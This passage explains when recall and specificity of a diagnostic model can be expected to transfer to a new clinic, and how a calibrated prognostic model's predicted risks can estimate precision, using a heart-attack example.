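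Authors should therefore explain why they expect recall and specificity to carry over. Their argument is strongest when the disease produces the findings, and when the evaluation included the mild cases and resembling conditions that the new clinic will see. If a prognostic model is well calibrated, a hospital can instead estimate precision by running the model on its own patients and averaging the predicted risks of those the model flags. In the heart-attack example, averaging over 150 patients with a 20% risk and 50 with a 50% risk gives the correct precision of 28% without outcome data. The method fails if the calibration does not carry over, so the hospital still needs to check some of the flagged patients' outcomes.
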